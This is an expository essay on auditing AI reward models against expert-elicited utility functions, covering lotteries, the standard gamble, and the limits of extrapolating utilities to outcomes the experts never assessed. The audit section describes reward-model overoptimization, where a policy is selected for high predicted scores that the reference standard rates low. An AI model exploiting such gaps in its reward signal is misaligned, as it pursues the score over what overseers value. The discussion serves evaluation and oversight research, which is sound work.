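# Outcomes outside the elicited set: what agreement on expert-assessed lotteries shows about an optimized policy

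## How is an expert-elicited utility function used as an audit standard, and where does its coverage end?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision analysts obtain one by asking people to choose between options and then finding numbers that reproduce the choices. Health economists use this procedure, called preference elicitation, to value states of illness, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to work out what an automated system should aim for. A utility function elicited from experts can also serve as an audit standard for checking whether a system trained on some other measure of success pursues what those experts value. But the experts answer questions about a limited set of outcomes, and a system that optimizes hard may bring about outcomes outside that set.

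### Lotteries and the standard gamble

Most of the questions concern lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as a 3/4 chance of one thing and a 1/4 chance of another. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between lotteries amount to maximizing an average. Their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents for a finite set of outcomes, rests on four axioms:

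- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: whoever ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, also ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, and changing nothing else, never makes that lottery worse.

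A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some function u exists such that the person ranks every lottery L by its expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where the o's are the outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every choice as it was, much as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather as it was. A utility of 7 therefore means nothing alone, but it does mean something that one improvement is worth three times another. The function also has a domain. It gives numbers to the outcomes in the set and to nothing else.

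The standard gamble is an interview question based on the continuity axiom. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. The analyst offers a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, then varies p until the person is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, and the utilities of Amsterdam and Cardiff are set to 0 and 1, the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5 it would be 4, which is also three quarters of the way up.

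Medical researchers use the same kind of question to measure the utility of health states. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, the conventional version offers a choice between a certain state of ill health and a gamble between perfect health and immediate death. The utility of the ill health is the probability of perfect health at which the respondent is indifferent. Few people can name that probability outright, so interviewers narrow it down through a series of choices. For *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, an interviewer might offer a certain good reconstruction against a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one, then lower the 95% to 90%, and so on until the patient took the certain result. If a patient gambles at 95% and declines at 90%, the utility of a good reconstruction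 is between 0.90 and 0.95. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, built their elicitation method on yes-or-no questions of this sort because people find it extremely difficult to quantify the strength of their preferences directly.

### Reward models and policies

The audit usually examines a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or outputs and that developers use to train or select an AI system's behaviour. Developers commonly train the reward model on comparisons in which a person sees two outputs and picks one. The standard fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the wider the gap between two scores, the more often people will pick the higher-scoring output. During the system's training, developers then search for the policy (the rule by which the system acts) that has the highest average score among policies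 close to the starting one.

A policy in its environment produces each outcome with some probability, so it is a lottery, and the expected utility formula applies to it directly. An elicited utility function can therefore serve as an audit standard. The same utilities that reproduce the experts' choices between small lotteries also assign a value to a whole policy, provided that every outcome the policy can produce has a utility.

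Lotteries supply information that plain comparisons leave out, namely how much better one outcome is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected text nearly every time in both cases, so a model that infers importance from choice frequencies would treat the two corrections as equally important. They prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the most preferred policy. They then asked annotators how much they would pay for each improvement, across more than 25,000 pairs of responses. A model trained on those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. This test somewhat favors the first model, which was trained on the kind of answer it had to predict.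 Still, the choices evidently carried much less information about magnitude than one assumes when inferring importance from choice frequencies.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor first divides the experts' lotteries into a set for fitting the utility function and a held-out set. It makes sense to test the fitted function on the experts' answers to the held-out lotteries before auditing anything else.

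Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, ran a close relative of this procedure for the allocation of donor hearts. Their 26 participants, from academic communities, compared pairs of profiles, each describing what a whole allocation system would achieve: average life-years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and four other measures. After about 40 questions on average, an algorithm had found each person's weights for the six measures. Ten further random questions per person served as the test. The fitted function predicted 75.8% of those answers exactly, and 91.2% if a miss by no more than 0.1 on the utility scale counts as agreement. So most of the misses were close calls. (The profiles were certain, not lotteries, so the answers carry no information about attitudes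 to risk.)

The auditor then uses the reward model to score every outcome in a held-out lottery, averages the scores weighted by probability, and checks whether the reward model ranks two lotteries in the same order as the standard. The usual summary is pairwise accuracy. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, defines it as the fraction of comparisons in which predicted and reference utility agree on the order. Comparing lotteries is a harder test than comparing outcomes that are certain. Suppose four outcomes have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of 2 or 4 has an expected utility of 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 has an expected utility of 2.5. A reward model that scores the best outcome at 10 instead of 5 still ranks all four outcomes correctly, but it scores the second lottery at 5, above the first.

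*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) gives an exact test for a narrower problem, in which reward functions are weighted sums of features. It derives a set of linear inequalities such that a robot whose weights satisfy them all is aligned with the human's reward function. The inequalities are specific to one environment, so an auditor who wants the same assurance in another has to derive them again.

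After the comparison, developers may train a policy on the reward model, or they may leave the system unchanged and use the model to pick the highest-scoring of N candidate outputs (best-of-N). The auditor then examines the resulting outcomes. This step is needed even when the model scores well on held-out comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) summarizes studies of overoptimization as finding that accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily produce a well-aligned policy. *Trusting Imagined Futures* therefore also counts how often the top-scored candidate is the best available, and flags cases with a high predicted utility, a low reference utility and a large gap between the two, which optimization favors because it selects only for a high score.

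In the heart study, the elicited function itself was the training target. The trained policy achieved 95% of the value that an allocator with perfect foresight could have reached, against 66% for current US practice. Those percentages were also calculated with the elicited function, so they measure how well the optimizer pursued the standard and give no independent evidence that the standard is right for the outcomes reached. Zilberstein and colleagues carefully distinguish the outcomes they asked about, which were hypothetical, normalized profiles, from the results feasible in practice, which the policy chooses among. Applying the elicited function to those results depends on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum.

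### Assessed, judgeable and not yet judgeable outcomes

The sections that follow use the example of a public-health planning system that allocates a budget. Analysts measure its results in thousands of healthy life-years gained, so 100 means 100,000 additional years of healthy life. Experts have judged lotteries over gains from 0 to 100. The optimized plan either reaches 1,000 or risks large losses, and no expert answered a question about either outcome.

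The assessed range is gains from 0 to 100, the outcomes that appeared in the lotteries the experts judged. Within this range, the standard is based on the experts' answers. Those answers may be noisy or inconsistent, but the auditor can look them up and, if necessary, ask the experts again.

Other outcomes are unassessed but judgeable, meaning that the experts could give a considered answer but nobody has asked them, perhaps because interviews are expensive or because no one expected the plan to lead there. One example is a moderate loss from closing clinics, of a kind that health officials have seen before. Leaving such gaps can be sensible. Regan and Boutilier deliberately leave parts of a reward function unassessed because near-optimal policies often do not depend on them. However, their method tracks the worst-case loss from these gaps, which is missing from an audit that reports only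 an accuracy figure.

Experts cannot yet judge some other outcomes. Suppose the plan gains its 1,000 by making every clinic in a country dependent on a form of automated care that nobody has lived with. Experts would probably still answer if pressed, but their answer might depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values rather than simply looking them up. If so, an expert who lacks the relevant reasons has little basis for an answer. The completeness axiom is also weakest here. Even for familiar outcomes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

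Whether an outcome falls within the elicited set depends on more than the number of life-years gained. Experts may be able to judge a gain of 1,000 from running a familiar vaccination programme in ten times as many places. But a gain of 80 can fall outside the set, even when the experts assessed gains of up to 100, if it all goes to one district and they never considered a plan like that. Planners care about who benefits. *VORTEX* (2025), on AI planning for public health, gives the example of a request to favour elderly patients slightly, even if this reduces short-term utility a little. A scale that counts only life-years cannot record that preference.

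### Two errors behind one disagreement

When the reward model and the standard rank two plans differently, the reward model may well be wrong. It may have relied on a feature that accompanied good outcomes in training but does not under the new plan. The audit exists to find such departures from the standard.

The standard may also differ from what the experts would say on reflection, if they had more time and information and could see their own inconsistencies. Some of this error comes from the answers themselves. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Together these choices violate independence, so any utility function an analyst fits to them will misrepresent at least one. Whether reflection would lead people to give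 up either choice is disputed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some values may be incommensurable, in which case there is no complete ranking for the standard to match.

The rest comes from the assumed shape of the function. In the heart study, the weighted sum did not fit about a quarter of the test answers. To see whether a more flexible predictor would do better, the researchers gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations. For the 13 people who had supplied explanations, the best of these predictors reached 79.2% accuracy, against 82.3% for the weighted sum. This is decent evidence, from a small sample, that the simple shape did not cause the misses on those questions, but it is not evidence about profiles unlike the ones in the questions.

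An auditor can, at least in principle, use the experts' answers to tell an error in the standard from an error in the reward model, but only within the assessed range. Beyond that range, both utilities are extrapolations. The standard's utility for a gain of 1,000 life-years comes from an extension, a rule that assigns utilities to outcomes outside the assessed range, while the reward model's comes from whatever its training happened to produce there. Suppose the standard levels off above 100 while the reward model keeps rising, so that the reward model ranks the risky plan higher and the standard ranks it lower. The experts might agree with the standard, or they might value the last life-year saved as much as the first, in which case the audit would wrongly penalize the reward model. Agreement between the two wouldn't show that either is right, since a reward model and a standard based on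 the same experts' judgments can easily extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The auditor can still ask the experts about the gain of 1,000 if it comes from a familiar programme on a larger scale. If it comes by means they do not understand, their answer would supply the missing number but would not show which of the two had been wrong.

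## What do answers about assessed outcomes imply about outcomes outside the range?

To value a plan that may gain 1,000, an auditor must assign that gain a utility. The experts' answers stop at 100, so the auditor has to combine them with an assumption about how the utility function continues above 100. Different assumptions give very different results. If the auditor assumes only the four axioms, the answers imply nothing about the utility of gaining 1,000.

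### Adding one new outcome

Suppose a function u reproduces every answer the experts have given about outcomes o₁ to oₙ, and the optimized plan then introduces a further outcome, z. Pick any number v, positive or negative. Let uᵥ be the function that equals u on the old outcomes and assigns v to z. Every lottery L that the experts have judged gives z a probability of 0, so its expected utility is

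EUᵥ(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ) + 0 × v.

The last term is zero whatever v is, so uᵥ reproduces the old answers exactly as well as u did. It also satisfies the axioms, as any utility function does. One expert might assign z a utility of 1,000,000 and another −1,000,000, yet both could be consistent and they would agree on every question so far. The same argument applies to a hundred new outcomes, each with its own arbitrary utility.

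A standard or a reward model could be right about every held-out lottery from the assessed range and still assign any value to z, because those lotteries also give z a probability of 0.

The utility of z, v, can determine which plan is better even when z is very unlikely. Take the example's utilities to be u(0) = 0, u(50) = 0.6 and u(100) = 1. Plan A gains 100 for certain, so its utility is 1. Plan B has a 1% chance of z and otherwise gives an even chance of 50 or 100, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01v. B is better if v is above 20.8. If the chance of z is only 0.1%, B is better if v is above 200.8. A lower probability raises the value v must exceed, but the experts' answers do not rule out any value of v.

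The axioms do settle comparisons between plans that have the same chance of the same new outcome, because its utility adds the same amount to both and cancels. Suppose two plans each have a 1% chance of making a country dependent on automated care. An auditor can still rank them by using the experts' answers about what happens in the other 99% of cases. The same method validly compares two versions of a plan that differ only in outcomes the experts assessed.

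### What carries over when people discover new outcomes

Economists have a theory of how beliefs and preferences should change when someone learns of a possibility they had never considered. One example in *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) is Columbus, who presumably thought about reaching India, turning back or losing ships, but could not have included finding a new continent among the possible outcomes.

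Karni and Vierø construct the possible states of the world from the available acts and the known consequences. A state specifies what every act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences make four states, and a third consequence raises the number to nine. They assume the person maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery, and they link the two periods with two more axioms. Under the first, invariant risk preferences, the person ranks lotteries over the old consequences just as before. Under the second, two acts that have the same results in all the new states keep their old order.

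These axioms imply that the new utility function extends the old one, keeping the same value for every old lottery, and that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states stays the same. Suppose a health official gives a 60% chance to a gain of 50 and a 40% chance to a gain of 100, then learns of a third possible result and gives it 10%. The first two chances fall to 54% and 36%, which are still in the ratio 3 to 2.

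The theorem predicts neither the 10% nor the utility of the third result. Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap in the probabilities and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar one, since it does not predict anyone's starting beliefs. In their model, as in the standard one, an analyst infers such numbers from the person's choices. An auditor would therefore need to hold another interview that includes questions about the new outcome.

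Even the part that carries over depends on the assumption that risk preferences stay the same across circumstances. In *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Liu, Chen and Xu (2021) argue that utility can depend on circumstances, and note that wearing a mask had a very different utility in 2020 than in normal times. A defender of invariant risk preferences could reply that wearing a mask during an epidemic is a different outcome from wearing one in an ordinary year, and that a full description would have distinguished them. That seems right, but the more circumstances an auditor writes into each outcome, the more of the plan's outcomes are ones the experts never judged.

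Later work has dealt mostly with the probability of surprises. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies people who cannot name what they might discover but can still have beliefs about how often something new will turn up. He derives a rule from axioms about choice in which the probability that the next item is new is (αN + θ)/(T + θ), where T is the number of items so far, N is the number that were new, and α and θ describe the person's expectations. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, someone who has reviewed 40 plans and found 6 new kinds of result should put the chance of finding a seventh in the next plan at about 10%. The rule requires each item to come from a similar process, which is doubtful for plans from a system that developers keep optimizing.

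When a discovery is unrelated to anything the person had in mind, the updating rule in Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) requires only that whatever seemed impossible before still seem impossible. Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet describe. But an auditor could not use a utility for undescribed consequences in general to judge whether this particular form of automated care is good or bad.

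### Two functions that fit the same answers

In practice, analysts assume more than the axioms. They often choose a family of utility curves with one or two adjustable parameters and fit it to the answers. The fitted curve then gives a utility for every gain, including those outside the assessed range.

Two common families both fit the example exactly. The power function is

u(x) = (x/100)^0.737,

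and the exponential function is

u(x) = (1 − (2/3)^(x/50)) / (5/9).

The experts' answers imply that the first 50 adds 0.6 to utility and the second adds 0.4, which is two thirds as much. The exponential function extends this pattern, so each further 50 adds two thirds as much as the one before. The same answers also imply that doubling the gain from 50 to 100 multiplies utility by 5/3. The power function extends this pattern instead, so every further doubling also multiplies utility by 5/3.

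The two functions are hard to tell apart within the assessed range. At a gain of 25, the power function gives 0.36 and the exponential function gives 0.33. The questions in the breast-cancer interviews narrowed a utility to an interval of 0.05, which is wider than this gap of about 0.03. Between 0 and 100, the gap is widest near a gain of 10, where it is about 0.04.

At 1,000 the power function gives 5.46 and the exponential function gives 1.80. Suppose the system must choose between a certain gain of 100 and a risky plan that gains either 1,000 or nothing. The risky plan is better under the power function if its chance of success exceeds 1/5.46, or about 18%. Under the exponential function, the chance must exceed 56%. An auditor using the power function would therefore approve a plan with a 30% chance of success, and an auditor using the exponential function would reject it, even though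 both functions agree very closely with the experts.

More precise interviews would not remove much of this disagreement. If the true utility of 50 could be anything from 0.58 to 0.62, the power function's value at 1,000 ranges from about 4.9 to 6.1 and the exponential function's from 1.6 to 2.1. The choice of family matters far more here than the noise in that answer. Asking the experts about a lottery that includes the gain of 1,000 would distinguish the two functions, if they can judge it. The next section covers which shape people's choices tend to follow at larger stakes.

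### What monotonicity and concavity add

An auditor who distrusts both formulas can make a weaker assumption about the curve and accept a range of values for u(1,000). One such assumption is monotonicity, which means that more healthy life-years are never worse. Since u(100) = 1, monotonicity implies that u(1,000) is at least 1, but it sets no upper limit.

Concavity means that each additional life-year adds no more than the one before, and for a single quantity like this it is equivalent to aversion to risk. Between 50 and 100, utility rises by 0.4 over 50 units, or 0.008 per unit. A concave function cannot rise faster than that after 100, so

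u(1,000) ≤ 1 + 900 × 0.008 = 8.2.

If the risky plan's chance of gaining 1,000 is below about 12%, the certain 100 scores higher under every concave function that fits the answers. An auditor who accepts concavity can therefore reject such a plan without choosing a formula.

For losses, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on utility. Between 0 and 50 the function rises by 0.012 per unit, and a concave function must be at least that steep to the left of 0. A loss of 500 therefore has a utility of at most −500 × 0.012 = −6. There is no lower bound, because a concave function can fall arbitrarily steeply below the assessed range.

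| Assumption | u(1,000) | u(−500) | Chance of 1,000 needed to match a certain 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms alone | any number | any number | undetermined |
| Monotonicity | at least 1 | at most 0 | anything up to 100% |
| Monotonicity and concavity | 1 to 8.2 | at most −6 | 12% to 100% |
| Power function | 5.46 | undefined | 18% |
| Exponential function | 1.80 | −102 | 56% |

More answers about outcomes inside the range would narrow these bounds only slightly. If the experts answered enough questions for the auditor to learn the whole curve from 0 to 100, the upper bound at 1,000 would depend on the slope at exactly 100. It would fall from 8.2 to 7.6 if the curve were the power function, and to 6.8 if it were the exponential one. The lower bound would still be 1, because a function that becomes flat immediately after 100 would fit the answers just as well.

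Losses are an even bigger problem because the power function is undefined for them. It is also infinitely steep at 0, so no concave function can extend it below 0.

The auditor needs another assumption to put a lower bound on the utility of losses. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses utility functions that are increasing, concave and limited to a maximum slope. If no single unit could change utility by more than 0.02, a loss of 500 would have a utility no lower than −10. But a concave function may be steeper below 0 than anywhere the experts have judged, so their answers can't supply the slope limit for that region.

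The utility function may not be concave. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, note that reliable information about shape is often unavailable and cite evidence of curves that are concave, then convex, then concave again. In the planning example, a gain of 1,000 might come from eradicating a disease, which would also end the need for the programme that fights it. Experts could reasonably value that at more than ten times a gain of 100, which would break the bound of 8.2 without contradicting any of their earlier answers. Many people also take risks to avoid losses, so the function may be convex below 0, in which case it need not be as low as −6 at a loss of 500.

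### Choosing by the worst case

The bounds suggest keeping an ambiguity set, which contains every utility function consistent with the answers so far and the stated assumptions about shape. Each new answer imposes an inequality and removes the functions that violate it. For example, if an expert prefers 25 for certain to a one-third chance of 100, that answer removes every function with u(25) below 1/3.

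*Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015) showed how to make decisions with such a set. Its criteria for membership include preferences between particular lotteries and general attitudes such as risk aversion. For each available decision, the method finds the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it, then selects the decision for which this lowest value is highest. The paper also gave formulations that computers can solve efficiently. The motive, according to Chen and colleagues, is that relying on one fitted function is risky when similar functions are equally plausible.

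In the example, the worst case for the risky plan is the function that becomes flat after 100. A gain of 1,000 is then worth no more than 100, so the rule selects a certain 100 over even a 99% chance of 1,000. The usual objection to worst-case choice is that it is too cautious when the set is large. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and to address it they take a central member of the set as the best single estimate and let the user decide how far the worst case may depart from it.

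That probably works well where the answers surround the uncertain values. Outside the range, there is little reason to choose the centre of the set. The midpoint between 1 and 8.2 is 4.6, but no expert's answer favours 4.6 over 2. Most of these methods also start by giving the best and worst outcomes utilities of 1 and 0, then fill in the curve between them, so they don't cover outcomes beyond those limits.

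The choice of limits can reverse the decision. Suppose the auditor sets u(1,000), instead of u(100), to 1 and keeps the same concave preferences. The utility of 100 is then between 0.12 and 1. A 20% chance of 1,000 is worth 0.2 under every function in the set, while a certain 100 is worth 0.12 in the worst case, so the rule selects the gamble. It selected the certain gain on the original scale.

Armbruster and Delage's paper also covers a version that compares certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the certain gain that is as good as the lottery. Certainty equivalents do not depend on the scale, so this version avoids the reversal and gives the cautious answer in both cases.

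Minimizing the largest possible regret, the approach that Regan and Boutilier use, is less cautious. On the original scale, with a chance p of gaining 1,000, the maximum regret is 8.2p − 1 for choosing the certain 100 and 1 − p for choosing the gamble. The gamble has the smaller maximum regret once p exceeds about 22%. That threshold seems more sensible than 100%, but it depends on the bound of 8.2, so the recommendation is no longer justified if concavity fails beyond 100.

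For the loss of 500, neither rule gives a useful answer without a floor. Any plan with even a one-in-a-million chance of such a loss has an unlimited worst case, so both rules rank it below any plan that stays within the assessed range.

### Several attributes

Most plans differ in more than one respect, and a structural assumption can help considerably with them. Suppose the planners also care about access, meaning whether people live near a clinic. If their utility function is additive, the value of a plan is the value of its life-years plus the value of its access.

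This makes the problem much smaller. With six attributes at five levels each there are 15,625 combinations, each of which could have its own utility. An additive function has only 24 numbers to find once the lowest level of each attribute is set to 0, and one of those merely fixes the scale. It also gives a value to combinations that nobody has judged. Suppose the utilities are

- 0 for no gain with poor access,
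- 0.6 for a gain of 100 with poor access, and
- 0.3 for no gain with good access.

The utility of a gain of 100 with good access must then be 0.9.

*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair of lotteries that can test the assumption. The first gives an even chance of both attributes being good or both being bad. The second makes exactly one attribute good, with an even chance of either. Each attribute has the same chance of being good in both lotteries, so someone with an additive function is indifferent between them. Someone who prefers the second lottery is averse to both attributes being bad together. For that person, a gain of 100 with good access is worth less than 0.9 but, by monotonicity, no less than 0.6.

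The first lottery in the test contains the combination whose value is in question, and if experts can judge that combination, the auditor could ask about it directly. The test is more useful at intermediate levels. Indifference there supports additivity over the part of the range the questions covered, and makes additivity more plausible, though not certain, for the extreme combinations. Wu and colleagues also point out that a risk-averse person's utility function need not be concave when there are several attributes, so the straight-line bounds from the previous example do not automatically apply.

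New combinations of known attributes are therefore the most favourable case for extending an elicited function. A higher level of a known attribute is harder, since additivity does not determine how the curve for life-years continues above 100. The heart-transplant study assumed a weighted sum, which makes every curve a straight line and so fixes its values beyond the assessed range. In the planning example, a straight line through the values at 0 and 100 life-years would give 1,000 life-years a value of 10, but it would also give 50 life-years a value of 0.5, and the experts gave 0.6.

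A new attribute is the worst case. Suppose every plan the experts judged left medical decisions to doctors, and the optimized plan hands them to an automated system. The auditor can add a term to the sum for this change, but the term was zero in every lottery the experts judged, so its size is as arbitrary as v was for the new outcome z. The additive form guarantees only that the term is the same in every plan that makes this change.

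The economist Kelvin Lancaster identified the same weakness in consumer theory in 1966. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote in a later paper, he objected that when a new good appears, a complete map of someone's preferences among the old goods "provides absolutely no information about the new preference map". He proposed describing goods by their characteristics, so that a new good could be a new mixture of familiar ones. This approach helps an auditor only to the extent that an outcome's characteristics are familiar.

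### When unlikely outcomes decide the comparison

So far, the planning system has had only one large gain to evaluate. A policy may instead have a long series of possible outcomes outside the range, each larger and less likely than the last. Suppose a plan has a 1/2 chance of gaining 400, a 1/4 chance of 1,600, a 1/8 chance of 6,400 and so on, with the gain quadrupling each time the probability halves.

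Under the power function, quadrupling a gain multiplies its utility by (5/3)², or about 2.8. Each outcome adds about 1.4 times as much to the expected utility as the one before, so the total is infinite. Under the exponential function, no outcome has a utility above 1.8, so the total is below 1.8.

Real gains are finite, and one could stop the series after ten steps. The tenth gain is about 105 billion life-years, or roughly 13 more years for everyone alive. The power function then gives the plan an expected utility of about 92. Around two thirds of this comes from the last three outcomes, which have a combined probability of less than 0.7%. The exponential function gives the plan an expected utility of 1.76, and less than 1% of this comes from the same three outcomes. The two functions differ by at most about 0.04 over the gains that the experts judged, but their values for this plan differ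 by a factor of about 50.

A bounded utility function, like the exponential one for gains, prevents unlikely outcomes from dominating in this way. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, prove that expected utility is finite for every possible probability distribution if and only if the utility function is bounded. But under the exponential function, a certain gain of 1,000 is better than a 99.9% chance of any larger gain, because 1,000 is so close to the limit. Someone who thinks that the last life-year saved matters as much as the first will find this unacceptable. Without a bound, a tiny chance of a large enough gain outweighs any certain benefit, which many people find just as hard to accept. The experts' answers about gains from 0 to 100 cannot settle this dispute, since a bounded and an unbounded function fit them equally well.

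Economists met the same difficulty with losses. Their standard utility function is a power function of consumption with constant relative risk aversion, which means that people's willingness to risk a given percentage of their consumption does not depend on how much they have. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, found that the existence of expected utility under this assumption is fragile and can depend on the probability distributions and prior information.

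In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) applied a similar argument to global warming. He pooled 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, added a rough allowance for feedbacks, and estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude. His main point was that experience contains too few extreme events to show how quickly probability falls as events become more extreme, so a careful forecaster should use a fat-tailed distribution, in which it falls slowly.

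Such a distribution causes trouble when combined with power utility. If y is the logarithm of consumption, the benefit of one more unit of consumption is proportional to e^(−αy), where α measures aversion to risk, so it grows exponentially as y falls. If the probability of a very low y shrinks more slowly than exponentially, the product of benefit and probability keeps growing and the expected benefit is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up any amount of consumption today to secure a little more in the future. Weitzman called it the dismal theorem. He avoided the infinity by imposing a limit related to the value of preventing the extinction of civilization, and concluded that the policy advice then depends critically on that value, which is presumably very large.

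Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem applies only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Ikefuji and colleagues objected to the utility function. They argued that power utility may describe ordinary levels of consumption well and still be wrong near zero, because a model that is good "in the center" need not be good "at the edges". They replaced power utility with functions compatible with fat tails, one of them exponential, and had experts settle the uncertain parameters by discussing quantities that are easier to interpret, such as the probability of a catastrophe. The resulting policies changed little under minor changes to those parameters. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular model.

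The critics are right that the infinity is avoidable, and asking experts for the probability of catastrophe is better than deriving it from a formula. But avoiding the infinity meant choosing a utility function for conditions nobody has experienced, which is the step Weitzman had questioned. Stability under small changes to the parameters also does not guarantee stability under a change of family, and the family was what mattered in the planning example.

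A function that works for one tail can also fail in the other. Ikefuji and colleagues consider only consumption above zero, where the exponential function is bounded. In the planning example, the function is bounded for gains but falls faster and faster for losses, reaching −102 at a loss of 500 and about −6,000 at a loss of 1,000. An auditor who adopted it to limit the utility of enormous gains would have to rate any plan with more than about a 1-in-3,300 chance of losing 1,000 as worse than doing nothing, no matter how much the plan would otherwise gain.

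## How well do human judgements carry over to larger or unfamiliar outcomes?

The experts' answers about gains from 0 to 100 fit several extensions beyond that range equally well, so an auditor needs another reason to prefer one. Evidence about how people choose when the lotteries change or the stakes rise could provide one. Economists have plenty of this evidence for money, and health researchers routinely rely on extrapolated values. There is much less evidence about outcomes that nobody has experienced, and most of it concerns how judgement fails.

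### New people and new lotteries

Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, describes a large test of extrapolation conducted with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang. The team collected 44 samples from 14 papers in experimental economics. In each sample, a different group of people had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two money prizes. The team fitted a predictor to one sample, used it to predict the answers in another, and repeated this for all 1,892 ordered pairs of samples.

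Two of the predictors, expected utility with a power function and cumulative prospect theory, came from economics. The first has a single parameter. The second treats gains and losses differently and allows for people overweighting or underweighting probabilities. The other two predictors, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and kernel regression (which predicts from similar past cases), are general-purpose machine-learning methods with no built-in theory of choice.

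When the team fitted and tested the predictors on answers from the same sample, the machine-learning methods predicted slightly better. Each had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 samples. An auditor who looked only at held-out answers from the same sample would probably choose the random forest.

The predictors ranked differently when they were applied to a new sample. To measure how well each one transferred, the team divided its error on the new sample by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to that sample. Wu calls this ratio transfer shortfall (normalized transfer error in an earlier version of the work). A ratio of 1 means that the transferred predictor matched the lowest error, and a ratio of 2 means that its error was twice as large.

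| Predictor | Average error within a sample (random forest = 1) | Normalized transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 4.4 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 6.0 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 6.8 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 33.2 |

All four methods did well in the easiest cases but differed in the worst ones. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, but rarely by much, and its error in the worst pair was more than 30 times as large. Expected utility, the least accurate method within a sample, had the lowest 95th percentile of error.

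The team tested whether the flexible methods had learned quirks of the people in the first sample. They used 30 samples from a single study, which had put almost exactly the same lotteries to people in 30 countries. Across these samples, the raw errors of the economic and machine-learning methods were indistinguishable. The team then regrouped the data so that each sample held everyone's answers to one lottery. When the methods had to learn from one lottery and predict another, the economic models did substantially better. They kept their advantage when the methods could learn from three or five lotteries.

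In a small example from Wu, a group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer predicts $3 for every lottery. A power function fitted to the same answer predicts about $10.80 for a lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, close to the $11 that people in the example give. The function comes closer because it relates one lottery to another. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, likewise says that economic models have the advantage when the test lotteries differ from the training lotteries.

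The gap in error between the random forest and prospect theory was widest when the training lotteries varied little. In three samples, the two prizes stayed the same and only their probabilities changed. According to a simple rule fitted to the results, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of these three samples, and about 1.4 times after training on any other sample.

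A learned reward model is more like the random forest than like expected utility, so these results give an auditor some reason to trust the standard when the two disagree about an unfamiliar lottery. But I would not put much weight on this in the planning example, because every lottery in the data had two money prizes.

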